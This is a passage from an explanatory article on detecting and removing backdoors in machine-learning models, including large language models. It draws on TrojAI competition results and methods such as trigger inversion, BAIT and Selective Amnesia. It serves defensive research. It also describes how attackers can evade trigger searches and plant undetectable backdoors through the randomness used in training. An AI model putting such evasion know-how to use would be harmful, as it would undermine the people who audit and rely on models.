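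The evaluators tested detectors on some of the discarded models, and the results differed greatly between two rounds. In a question-answering round, most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4, where the competition had required more than 0.75, but the detectors' AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. In a round on large language models, the four best detectors had all scored a perfect AUC of 1.0. On 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models are too few for the exact scores to mean much, but a detector that was perfect on strong backdoors could still do badly on weaker ones.

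### Backdoors that nobody planted

Even without an attacker, a model can learn something that works like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to treat a pitch as strong evidence of a school. Anyone who knew this could hide a base by building a pitch beside it. The pitch would then act as a trigger, even though nobody had tampered with the training data or the model.

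Researchers call such a shortcut a natural backdoor, or natural Trojan. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of implanted backdoor have natural counterparts that are widespread in ordinary models. Examples include small patches that change an image classifier's answer and words that change how a downloaded model classifies a text's sentiment.

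TrojAI's evaluators suspected that natural backdoors were causing false alarms, so they looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. If different detectors tend to be wrong about the same clean models, a second detector's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

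Many of the misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training, in which a model is trained on deliberately disturbed inputs to make it more robust. In one language round, half of the misjudged models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. But many other clean models shared these features and were judged correctly, and the evaluators didn't establish that the misjudged models contained natural backdoors.

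The evaluators then searched for natural triggers in models that recognise traffic signs. For each model, a program designed patches to make the model misread a sign. Some patches reproduced a trigger that the organisers had implanted. Among the rest, patches about the size of the implanted triggers worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. None of these worked more than 80% of the time, while the implanted triggers worked almost every time. The evaluators concluded that natural and implanted triggers differed enough for the competition's labels to remain valid.

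That gap isn't always clear. Reese and colleagues say that in object detection, patches can succeed more than half the time on normally trained models, while the triggers that a search recovers from backdoored models often work only 50% to 70% of the time. Implanted backdoors can also be weaker than natural ones. A separate competition used an image classifier with eight backdoors set off by ordinary objects in the picture, such as a fork or a doughnut, and these worked between 18% and 43% of the time.

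This makes it less clear what a false positive is. TrojAI labelled a model clean if the organisers hadn't put a backdoor in it, so flagging a clean model counted as an error even when the detector had found a natural trigger that worked. A buyer who wants to know whether the seller is honest would also count that as an error, but for a buyer who wants to know whether an outsider could manipulate the model, the detector was right.

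Some of the 376 clean models flagged in the earlier example might therefore be unsafe to use, while others might only have unusual weights, and the test does not distinguish between them.

Ex-Ray, a method by one of the TrojAI teams, is one way to tell natural triggers from implanted ones. It starts with a trigger, found by another program, that makes the model mistake one class for another. It then compares the internal features the trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, a trigger that makes the model mistake the first person for the second by imitating the second's nose is natural, while a yellow square with the same effect is suspicious. Adding Ex-Ray improved one scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%. An attacker could presumably get past it by building a trigger from the natural differences between two classes.

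### Searching for the trigger

A weight test gives a probability or a score. Reese and colleagues point out that it doesn't provide explicit evidence of a backdoor, such as the trigger itself. A buyer who complained could tell the seller only that the model's weights were unusual, and the seller could attribute that to unusual training.

Trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that activates a backdoor, can provide better evidence. The method described in *UNICORN* (2023) requires access to the model and a small set of correctly labelled clean inputs. The tester doesn't need to know the target class, because the program tries every class.

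For an image classifier, the program chooses a possible target class and adds the same pattern to every clean image. It then calculates how to change the pattern so that the model gives the target class more often. The calculation is much like the one used in training, except that it adjusts the pattern and leaves the weights alone. The program tries to make this total as small as possible:

(error in producing the target class) + σ × (size of the pattern)

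The second term is necessary because a large enough change can turn any image into any class. For example, pasting a picture of a cat over a dog will make even an untampered classifier label the image "cat". σ sets the penalty for size, and Neural Cleanse, an early method, gradually raises it to find a small pattern. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model is suspect. Like Dixon's Q, Neural Cleanse uses a model's classes as references for each other, but it compares their behaviour rather than their weights.

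A tester can then add the recovered pattern to new images. If the model reliably gives the same wrong answer for many different objects, it has an exploitable weakness, and anyone with the model can repeat the test. The result doesn't prove that someone planted the weakness, because the pattern might be a natural trigger.

The pattern may also be hard to recognise. In the competition with the fork and doughnut triggers, 100 people tried to identify recovered triggers from a list of eight options. With one method, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 13% recognised a jaguar-skin texture, about what guessing would give.

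Searching takes much longer than reading weights. DFBScanner checks a model's last layer in about a millisecond. In TrojAI's first object detection round, detectors had ten minutes per model, but several existing search methods needed an average of 50 hours because they had to consider many combinations of the object to attack, the wrong answer to produce and the place to put the pattern. ODSCAN, designed for this task, starts many of these searches but continues only the promising ones, which reduced the time to a few hundred seconds.

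Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as models grew larger. The best team's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four image rounds, and between 0.92 and 0.95 in four language rounds in 2021. In the 2023 object detection round, ODSCAN reached 0.93, while a detector that read the raw weights was close to chance.

But results varied greatly between teams. In one image round, the best team scored 0.93 and another scored 0.61. Reese and colleagues say these methods performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, but their list includes some detectors that don't reconstruct a trigger. The ones for agents in a simulated world, for example, measured how strongly small changes in the agent's observations affected its decisions.

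The search also depends on assumptions about the trigger. A program looking for a small patch may miss a filter that changes the whole image. *BEAGLE* (2023), a study of how to investigate backdoor attacks, found that trigger inversion is ineffective when the tester doesn't know the specifics of the attack. A TrojAI team showed that attackers can design backdoors to evade this kind of search. Failing to find a trigger is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one.

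### Screening first, searching second

Reese and colleagues suggest screening weights first and then using trigger inversion to check the suspicious models. In the earlier example, this would mean searching 474 models instead of 10,000. At ten minutes each, the searches would take 79 hours instead of 1,667.

The second step could also remove many false alarms. Suppose, using invented rates, that the search finds a trigger in 90% of the flagged models that have a backdoor and in 10% of those that don't. About 88 backdoored models and 38 clean ones would remain under suspicion, so the share of suspects that are backdoored would rise from 21% to 70%.

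That calculation assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If a natural backdoor can affect both the weights and the search, a clean model that one test wrongly flags is more likely to be wrongly flagged by the other, and the improvement will be smaller. Running the search only on models that the weight test flags saves time and reduces false alarms, but it misses at least as many backdoors as the weight test alone, because the search never examines the models that passed.

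For large language models, neither step is dependable. Weight analysis tends to get worse as models grow, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>14</sup> possible three-token triggers. A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, with no fixed wording to search for. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis and say that these developments make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

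TrojAI's results were mixed. The team that won its first round on large language models used BAIT, which searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed response tends to continue it once it has the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning. Across 125 models from TrojAI and elsewhere, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from trigger inversion. BAIT works when the hidden response is fixed text, but a backdoor that changes how a model behaves may have no such text to find. In a later round on models trained to follow instructions, every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6.

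### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Theoretical papers such as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describe backdoors in certain kinds of network that no efficient inspection of the weights can find, assuming particular mathematical problems can't be solved in a reasonable time.

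This limits what a pass can prove. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, passing any series of efficient weight tests could not lower the chance that a model has one much below 0.1%. But the theory doesn't make every backdoor undetectable. Many attackers will use simpler methods that leave traces screening can catch.

A buyer can also rely on controls over how the model was made, instead of inspecting the finished weights for tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that, for some training methods, a seller could use the agreed program and data and still plant a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in training. The buyer would therefore need assurance about those numbers too. A checksum could then confirm that the delivered file was the one the process produced.

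A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that this can work in some cases, even for undetectable backdoors. The defender uses the suspect model's answers and correctly labelled examples, without inspecting the weights. One version of the defence replaces the whole model, and another produces a safer answer for one input at a time.

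TrojAI's teams tried more practical methods, mostly without such proofs. Selective Amnesia first trains the suspect model on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its proper task. It then retrains the model on that task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Defenders can use this method without knowing the trigger.

The buyer doesn't know which models have backdoors, so they have to give every model this treatment, and any harm to clean models matters a great deal. In one TrojAI test on street signs, a simple method that deleted some weights left clean models only 51% accurate. A method that corrected a network's internal values while the network ran left them 98% accurate and reduced the triggers' success rate to 7%. But this method was trained on 288 labelled models, half of them backdoored, so it may work less well on unfamiliar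 backdoors.

Reese and colleagues say that no current method can guarantee complete removal of a backdoor. Testing the treated model for a remaining backdoor involves all the same difficulties as detecting one in the first place, and if the original backdoor was undetectable, a clean result would not show that it was gone.
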